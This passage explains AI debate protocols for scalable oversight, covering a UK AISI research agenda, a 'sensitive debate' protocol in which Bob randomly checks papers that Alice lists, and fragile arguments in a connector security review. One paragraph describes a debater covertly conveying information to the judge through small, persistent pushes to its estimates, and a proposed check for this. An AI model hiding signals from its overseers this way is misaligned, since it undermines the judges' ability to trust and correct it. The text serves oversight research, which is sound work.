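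This protocol omits the counterarguments of the original debate. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda asks whether a better protocol could restore them, along with cross-examination, without again allowing obfuscated arguments. It also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that hides what will be asked next. For example, a debater called Alice might claim that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her conclusion. She must first list the ones that do. Her opponent, Bob, then picks one of those at random to examine. If Alice lists 66 papers but her claim is false, no more than 49 papers support her conclusion, so she has listed at least 17 that don't. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of these, and he can improve his odds by repeating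 the process.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only for most questions. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false claim would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

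This is a problem for a security review. If the connector has 1,000 functions and all of them must be harmless for it to be safe, one false answer changes the verdict. Alice would lose by arguing this way even if the connector were safe, so she would need a less fragile argument, which may not exist. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, obtaining judgements without using any knowledge of how people make them. AISI expects most real problems to include at least one such fragile step.

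A debater can also mislead the judge without losing or causing a wrong verdict. Holland and colleagues study the protocol with the caffeine example, in which the judge tolerates small errors in the estimates. A debater can push each estimate slightly up or down to convey information about something else. Each push is too small to make the debater lose, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for pushes that persist over several rounds. This check adds to the judge's work and limits only this kind of signal.

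AISI's agenda also lists the independence of evidence as an open problem. If ten isolated copies all call the connector safe, but one policy produced all ten answers, together they are worth no more as evidence than one answer. AISI asks how overseers could tell in practice whether answers are independent, and whether oversight methods such as debate could help. If the debaters were copies of the same model, their independence would be in doubt too.
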